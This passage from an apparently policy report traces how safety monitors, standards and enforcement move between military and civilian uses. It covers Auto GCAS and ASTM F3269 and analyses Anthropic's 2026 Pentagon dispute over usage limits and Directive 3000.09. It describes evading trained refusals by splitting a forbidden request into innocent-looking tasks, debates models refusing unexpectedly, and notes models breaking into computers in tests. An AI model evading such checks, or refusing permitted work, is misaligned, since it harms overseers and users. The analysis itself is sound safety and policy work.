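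Soldiers were probably more likely to keep safeguards that protect the drone itself, because these are useful to them too. A drone that can hover without constant corrections, or land before its battery runs out, is as useful at the front as in civilian use. Soldiers may be less likely to keep automatic return after a lost signal, since it could lead the enemy to the pilot. These are inferences from what the functions do, because there seems to be no published count of which ones soldiers keep.

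Geofencing also declined for reasons other than war. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings pilots could dismiss. Civilian pilots still had to obey the law, but DJI's software now blocked them from fewer areas.

In a July 2025 memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded policies that he thought had slowed the purchase of small drones. He told the armed services to treat these drones as consumables, more like munitions than aircraft, and let colonels and Navy captains approve purchases. In February 2026 the Pentagon began trials under its Drone Dominance Program, in which military operators fly competing companies' cheap attack drones. The results help determine orders.

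The new policy mainly concerns how much risk is acceptable and who accepts it. An officer who expects to lose many drones has little reason to pay for the reliability that a civil regulator would want for flights over a town. But this tolerance makes sense only for losing the drone itself, because even a cheap drone can kill the soldier who launches it if the warhead goes off early.

### How an F-16 takes control from its pilot

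Ground collision avoidance is different because the technology is itself a safeguard. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies a fighter aircraft away from the ground if the pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up, or concentrates on a target for too long. It came out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

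The system works in a continuous loop:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the terrain around and ahead of it in a digital map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. If that path is about to come too close to the ground, it takes control.
4. The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is no longer heading towards nearby terrain, the pilot gets control back.

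Auto GCAS deliberately acts later than a pilot normally would. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists this delay as one of the system's design principles and explains that acting earlier could disrupt the mission. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have little trust in a system that kept pulling them away from the ground. They can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

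*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average rate of the fall.

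AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98 per cent would require knowing how many aircraft hit the ground despite having it. AFRL, which helped develop the system, does not give that number alongside the saves.

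### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

Auto GCAS works regardless of why an aircraft is diving. Hobbs and colleagues use it as an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple mechanism checks a more complicated controller while the system is running. The controller can be a person or a program. The mechanism passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

The difficulty lies in defining "safe". Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could save it. The monitor therefore has to consider what the brakes can still do. If a car has speed v, can brake at a rate a, and needs time t to react, it is safe only while its distance d from the wall satisfies:

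d ≥ vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The formula does not depend on who or what is driving, so the same limit applies to a cautious human and a neural network. If the company retrains the network, engineers do not have to verify the monitor again. This makes run-time assurance attractive for AI systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their code and design.

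The guarantee holds only if the assumed numbers, such as the braking rate, are right. On ice that cut the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared, the same car would need 210 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee can fail when the real system differs too much from the model, and that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

The method also works best for harms that engineers can define in advance and measure. A computer can calculate an aircraft's distance from the ground, but no similar measurement shows whether a chatbot has misrepresented an intercepted message. AI companies put classifiers around their models for a similar purpose, but these usually learn from data too and make their own mistakes.

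### How the monitor became a civilian standard

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook, who was at the University of Tulsa, and Skoog, who led NASA's research on autonomy, describe how the fighter system led to the standard. Work on the system began in the mid-1980s and finished in 2011. Starting in 2012, before the Air Force had put the system into service, the developers restructured the software so it could be adapted to any aircraft and worked with the FAA on private planes and small drones.

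Between 2015 and 2017 the researchers added more monitors for small drones, including a geofence and a system for forced landings. Two monitors could call for different manoeuvres, so the researchers wrote rules for choosing between them, which could put protecting human life ahead of saving the drone. Hook and Skoog summarise the FAA's reaction as "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM International, a technical standards body, set up a working group to turn the concept into a standard and published it as F3269 in October 2017.

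Hook and Skoog were describing the influence of their own project, but the standard supports their account. The second edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example and mentions the F-16. The dates and citations therefore suggest that the standard's approach came from the fighter programme, which was only partly military because NASA was involved. The general idea may have had several origins, since Hobbs and colleagues list similar designs in cars, walking robots and spacecraft.

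A system that follows F3269 has four trusted parts. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor looks for danger, a recovery function can take over, and a switch connects either the recovery function or the "complex function" to the aircraft. The complex function is anything that has not gone through accepted aviation checks, such as those in the software guideline DO-178. In the worked example, the complex function is the pilot. ASTM accepts a licence as some evidence of a pilot's competence, but not as enough to rule out every human failure.

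The system protects the aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM expresses this using sets of operating conditions:

D(RTA) = [D(RF₁) ∪ D(RF₂) ∪ …] ∩ [D(M₁) ∪ D(M₂) ∪ …]

Each RF is a recovery function and each M is a monitor. ∪ combines the conditions that different parts can handle, and ∩ keeps only those that both groups can handle. Suppose a drone can detect obstacles day and night, but its only recovery function is a landing guided by a daylight camera. The system covers only daylight flights, and the standard requires the designer to make sure that nobody relies on it at night.

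The monitor's purpose changed as it moved. On the F-16, it guards against human failure. In F3269, the complex function it monitors can also be a machine-learning autopilot, or a car component with a long service record but no aviation paperwork. Aircraft could then use car-industry technology without its makers having to repeat years of work under aviation rules.

The method came with neither a risk threshold nor enforcement. ASTM leaves designers to work out how reliable the trusted parts must be from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The first edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) offered a way to give evidence to civil aviation authorities. Four years later, ASTM acknowledged that there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Following the standard did not guarantee approval.

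### The Pentagon's guides and the civilian rules

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends "deterministic checkpoints", at which a person or a predictable program reviews what an autonomous system plans to do. It gives the ASTM standard F3269-17 as an example. The Air Force had first used the idea behind this monitor on the F-16 in 2014, and within seven years it had become a civilian standard and returned to military guidance. Military research on such monitors continues. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a related method on the VISTA F-16, a research jet, and cites a paper about the ASTM standard.

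The 2021 guide replaced the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). Erwin reported that the 2007 guide was the Pentagon's first comprehensive safety guidance for unmanned vehicles shared by several services. Demmick (2016), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, dates the start of the work to about 2003 and says that about 80 experts took part. The work produced 30 "precepts", or general safety goals, including one to treat a vehicle as unsafe until someone had verified that it was safe. When the Pentagon compared the precepts with more than 115 existing documents, it found 12 that no policy covered.

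Civilian rules were less developed at that time. In February 2007 the FAA had stated that commercial drone operators needed its specific approval, but the statement gave little guidance on how to design a safe drone. The guide came out that June, five months before the Urban Challenge and four years before ISO 26262. The Pentagon did borrow from civilian automation that was already in use. The guide cited American safety standards for industrial robots and guided factory vehicles, and took its definition of "automatic mode" from the robot standard.

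By August 2021 there was much more civilian guidance to draw on. American and European regulators had detailed drone rules, and UL 4600 had been available for 16 months. The new guide covers ground vehicles, but its references include none of the road-vehicle standards. Apart from F3269 and DO-178, nearly all the technical standards it lists are military. The 2007 guide had involved NASA, the civilian standards agency NIST, private industry and universities, whereas the Pentagon credits the 2021 guide to experts from the military departments. The narrower team may explain why the road-vehicle standards are missing, though its members could also have considered them and found them unsuitable.

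The revision dealt mainly with autonomy. Demmick had pointed out that under the 2007 guide an autonomous system could take over any function, with no guidance to ensure a person stayed involved. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex, 2018) presented a draft that addressed this and other gaps, including AI and the testing of autonomous functions. The final version called for operators to be able to disable a system's learning, and for newly learned behaviour not to affect safety functions until someone had validated it.

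Some of the wording became weaker after 2018. The draft said the operator "must" be able to abort a mission, but the final version says the operator "should" be able to, "if appropriate and feasible". The draft also said that an autonomous system "shall" engage only targets that a human had defined in advance, which also became "should". Programmes are still supposed to record any departure from the precepts and have the official responsible for the risk review it. The industry committee that adapted MIL-STD-882 for general use had also changed "must" to "should".

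Other differences reflect what each sector is trying to prevent. The 2007 guide listed loss of the vehicle among its nine main types of accident. The 2021 guide left it out of its five examples, although its definition of a mishap still covered lost equipment. Much of each guide deals with weapons firing by accident or at the wrong target, which civilian drone rules have little reason to cover. In January 2021 the FAA published rules requiring most civilian drones to broadcast their own position and that of the pilot or launch point. Soldiers in Ukraine soon began removing a similar feature from their drones because it put their lives at risk.

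The table sets out the three cases by the five things that can move:

| What can move | Driverless cars | Drones | Ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | From DARPA's races to Google from 2009 | Military first, then cheap civilian models into war by 2016 | Developed for fighters, then adapted for private planes and small drones from 2012 |
| Method | Chase vehicles did not suit city driving; safety cases came from civilian industry | Civil regulators graded flights by risk; soldiers removed geofencing | The simple monitor moved to civil aviation and back |
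| Written standard | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, mostly from civilian industry | Separate civilian and military rules | ASTM F3269 in 2017, then the Pentagon's guide in 2021 |
| Risk threshold | None in UL 4600; Waymo compares its cars with human drivers | Civilian rules protect people below; the Pentagon tolerates losing small drones | No shared threshold; depends on each aircraft's safety assessment |
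| Enforcement | Stayed with civilian regulators | Stayed separate, under regulators and commanders | Stayed separate, under the Air Force and civil aviation authorities |

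## Can a supplier hold the military to its limits? The Anthropic dispute and the other AI contracts

Even when methods and standards for driverless cars, drones and ground collision avoidance moved between the military and civilian sectors, each sector kept its own means of enforcement. AI companies have tried to change this by putting limits on military use into their contracts and models. If those limits bind the armed forces, a civilian supplier can enforce safety practices in defence as well as supply the technology. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the clearest test so far. The Pentagon refused two of Anthropic's limits and then designated the company a national security risk. Two federal courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

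### Three kinds of usage restriction

A supplier can write a restriction into the contract, train it into the model, or enforce it by monitoring how people use the model. Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of its model, Claude, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic makes users agree to a usage policy, trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity.

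The Pentagon used a different version, Claude Gov, with weaker monitoring. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores. The company also could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. It therefore had no technical way to enforce its contractual limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

Suppose an analyst asks a model to track thousands of Americans using their phone records, which the contract forbids. If the contract is the only safeguard, the model does the work and the supplier probably never finds out. A model trained to refuse such requests might decline, but it might not recognise the request if the analyst splits it into small, innocent-looking tasks. A monitor that examines many requests together is more likely to detect the pattern, but this helps the supplier only if it receives the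 alert and can act on it.

| Where the restriction is | What happens if a user breaks it | How the customer can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the contract | Nothing, unless the supplier finds out and objects | Refuse to sign, renegotiate, or ignore it and risk a dispute |
| Trained into the model | The model declines, if it recognises the request | Get the developer to train a version that refuses less, or switch to another model |
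| In monitoring | The supplier can investigate or cut off access, if it runs the monitor | Insist on running the monitor itself, or choose a supplier that does not require one |

The customer usually needs the developer's help to remove a trained restriction. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. But because the restrictions are trained in, Anthropic cannot tighten them on a model that the Pentagon is already using. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to deploy it.

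### From a contract clause to a security designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company, one of four it made with frontier AI companies.

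The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

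Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged draft terms from December to early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

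Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

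Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic filed a case against each. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, which had the other case, declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the harm of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

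MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that, as a result, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. It also reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the first case without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The designation in that case relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military information systems. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin held that this language refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

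The Pentagon's technical case had also weakened during the lawsuit. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon controlled which versions it deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

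Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways. It had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment prohibits, and it had given the company no proper notice or chance to respond before acting. Her main evidence of retaliation was what Trump and Hegseth had written. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the risk memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly.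 Lin rejected this partly because the company had imposed the same limits for two years without a recorded complaint about supply chain risk.

The ruling did not make Anthropic's limits binding on the Pentagon. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another company. Lin blocked the measures that went beyond that choice, especially Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

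That ban could have mattered more to suppliers in general than losing military sales. Boulanin and Verbruggen observed that large civilian technology companies can refuse military terms because most of their customers are elsewhere. A ban on dealing with any defence contractor would threaten those customers too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures, which Anthropic estimated could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If the Pentagon could lawfully impose such a ban, few companies could afford to insist on a restriction.

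### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The second designation relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed the kind of national security risk the law covers.

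The majority gave more weight than Lin did to restrictions built into the model. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges noted that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

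Lin's finding that Anthropic has no access to deployed models does not fully answer this concern. Even if a supplier can't shut a model off remotely, the model can still refuse an order at the wrong moment because of how it was trained. A commander may not care whether Claude stopped because Anthropic intervened or because Anthropic had trained it to stop.

But the Pentagon can test a model for unwanted refusals before deploying it, although combat may produce requests that testers didn't anticipate. The concern also applies to other companies, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On its own, the concern would justify testing any model before buying it, but not singling out Anthropic.

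The judges had discussed unpredictability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, objected that the Pentagon had not supported its claims. She saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government". Her view at the hearing was close to Lin's view that an unpredictable product and a stubborn supplier do not amount to sabotage.

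The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The majority thought the president and the defence secretary should be the ones to weigh the risks of using a restricted model against those of using an unrestricted one.

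### How both rulings can stand

The rulings are about different designations under different laws, so enforcing one does not violate the other. The laws' wording may also matter. The 2018 Act is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent because it refers to "any person", while the 2010 law refers to sabotage by "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit's decisions also do not bind Lin, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

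| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No, because open disagreement over terms is not sabotage | Yes, and the Pentagon had ample support for finding one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
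| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, because the measures came first | Yes |
| Result | The measures are unlawful, but the Pentagon can stop buying | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems |

The Pentagon does not have to use Claude under either ruling, so the practical outcome for its own purchases is much the same. The rulings differ more for contractors. Even under the 2010 law, the designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told Lin's court in the spring that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

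The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results, because they looked at the same events and disagreed about the Pentagon's motive and whether it had treated Anthropic fairly. Higher courts may have to settle the disagreement. The government had already appealed Lin's March order, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

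On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. Even a full reversal would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The case was still open in November.

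### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can replace a president and Congress can prohibit a use of AI, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. If each supplier could forbid lawful uses, the armed forces' options in a war would depend on the private views of several companies, and those views could change. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made this point after the April order, saying that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

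Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company can criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

As an example of this uncertainty, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If drones were two minutes from a base, a commander could not wait for an executive to answer the phone. He cited the meeting to support his claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.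 Anthropic may have meant the exception as a concession, but it would have made little difference for urgent decisions.

Anthropic's best argument is that a maker may decline to supply its product for work it considers the product unfit to do. Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. This is a familiar safety practice. If a jet engine maker refused to approve flights above the temperature at which it knows the blades begin to fail, nobody would call that a veto over air power.

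However, under the Pentagon's own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers describe a hazard and a named official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it good grounds to warn the Pentagon or decline to sell. That knowledge is a weaker basis for controlling what the military does after the sale, when an official may know more about the mission and the alternatives. Anthropic could reply that the official's judgement depends on the quality of the evidence about the model, much of which comes from the company.

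Reliability is also a better argument for the limit on autonomous weapons than for the limit on surveillance. If Claude could identify targets more accurately than soldiers do, the reliability case against using it in autonomous weapons would mostly disappear, but greater accuracy could make the surveillance problem worse. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a question of reliability. But his broader point was that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written for. An agency might lawfully hold dozens of scattered records about each person that no analyst has time to combine, and a model could combine them for millions of people. This is an argument about what the law should be, and Congress has a better claim than a supplier to settle it. Until Congress does, a contract that permits "all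 lawful uses" may allow uses that legislators never considered.

Anthropic had support from former defense leaders as well as from within the technology industry. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs for the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides may have disagreed little about what the military should do in the near future, and mainly about whether a supplier could have a say in it. That makes the case unusually good evidence about enforcement, because an immediate need for the forbidden uses cannot explain the Pentagon's refusal.

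### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that many of them had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its published terms allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance mostly refer to existing law and policy. For example, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit would have applied whether or not the law required human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen it.

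OpenAI conceded more in its contract than Anthropic would, but kept more control over monitoring because it runs the safety checks around its models itself. Anthropic had stricter written limits but no way to see whether the Pentagon was following them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right because the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract before releasing it.

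Less is known about Google and xAI, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published its reports. Hegseth's January order would require any new contract to allow all lawful uses, but it does not show whether either company also negotiated monitoring or other safeguards.

A lawful-use clause also leaves trained refusals in place. A model can decline a request that the contract permits, and the customer cannot retrain it without the developer's help. The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", a request aimed at this remaining restriction. OpenAI says it kept the phrase out of the signed contract, but the request was still a logical next step for a buyer that had already removed most contractual limits. It could also have been reasonable, depending on which refusals the Pentagon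 wanted to remove. A model that will not discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team, but one that never refuses would also obey an intruder using a soldier's stolen password.

Suppliers that want their limits to bind the military must therefore choose between relying on the contract alone and keeping the technical means to enforce it. A contractual limit is the easiest to defend as an ordinary business term, and Anthropic's inability to interfere with Claude helped it win before Lin. But that inability also meant that the Pentagon could have ignored the limits without the company knowing. A supplier with live monitoring and the power to cut off access could enforce its terms, at least until the customer left. It would also have the kind of control over military operations that Michael accused Anthropic of wanting, and a court would find it harder to dismiss the risk of interference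 as hypothetical.

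## Who writes the rules and who enforces them?

Neither ruling in the Anthropic dispute required the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. A rule that binds the military therefore has to come from its own chain of command or from the law, and legislators wrote most of the law on dangerous machines for civilian uses. Inspections, fines and lawsuits work only where somebody has authority, so enforcement is the hardest of the five things to move between sectors.

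### Where certification and lawsuits stop

Civilian enforcement has two main stages. A regulator such as the FAA checks an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and if the aircraft later harms someone, a court can make the manufacturer pay damages. Much of this is public because investigators publish crash reports and lawsuits often reveal internal documents.

Neither stage fully applies to the armed forces. American law classes military aircraft as "public aircraft", which the services certify themselves. Suing the manufacturer is also harder. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In 1988 the Supreme Court held, in Boyle v. United Technologies, that a manufacturer is not liable for such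 a defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Manufacturers have even more protection when their systems are used in combat. Relatives of people who died when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because Congress had not allowed claims arising from combat.

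A frontier AI company might struggle to meet the first condition in the Boyle case, because a specification can hardly describe precisely how a language model will behave. The condition about warnings gives the company a reason to tell the military about faults. But if its model contributed to a death in combat, the relatives would probably still have no claim.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive can investigate the Ministry of Defence but cannot prosecute it, because the Crown is immune. After three army reservists died as a result of a special forces selection march in Wales in 2013, the regulator issued a Crown censure, which formally records that it would have had enough evidence to prosecute if the ministry were not immune. The censure was public but carried no fine.

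### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's internal check on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Senior officials must approve such a weapon twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will either stay within the intended time and area or stop and ask for instructions. They also examine the test plans, a preliminary legal review and the risk to anything that is not a target.

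Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. The reviewers want results from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to interfere. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch its functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it does something unexpected. The reviewers are supported by a working group whose members must all be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. If the reviewers refuse approval, the programme cannot go ahead.

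Many systems do not need this review. A Navy gun that automatically shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship while a sailor supervises is exempt, because it defends the ship against objects rather than people. A drone that searches for enemy tanks and attacks them without further orders would need both approvals. A guided weapon that attacks only targets an officer has selected would need neither, even if software found and ranked the targets. The directive does not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence, because it is not a weapon, and most publicly known military uses of frontier AI are closer to the chatbot than to the drone. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber weapons, although frontier models have already broken into other companies' computers during tests.

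Software changes are another difficulty. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. Engineers may be able to tell whether a new radar is a substantial change, but retraining a neural network can alter its behavior in ways that nobody notices until it is in use.

The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set a numerical risk threshold itself. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Programmes must also follow MIL-STD-882E, which likewise leaves an official to decide what is acceptable. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review, and any reviewing official can request the waiver.

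The public can read the directive but not the results of the weapon reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers have approved or whether they have rejected any.

### The order to rewrite the directive

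The directive's public text did not change in 2025, but the Pentagon's capacity to check weapons shrank. That May, Hegseth cut the operational testing office to 46 people, about half its previous government staff. Under the directive, that office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programmes.

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memos that set a wartime pace for adopting AI, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

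A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the deadline. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He pointed out that an ally might close its bases or airspace to the United States after an accident, which would give an enemy a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. His letter also asked whether the Pentagon's new group for autonomous warfare had any staff working on civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

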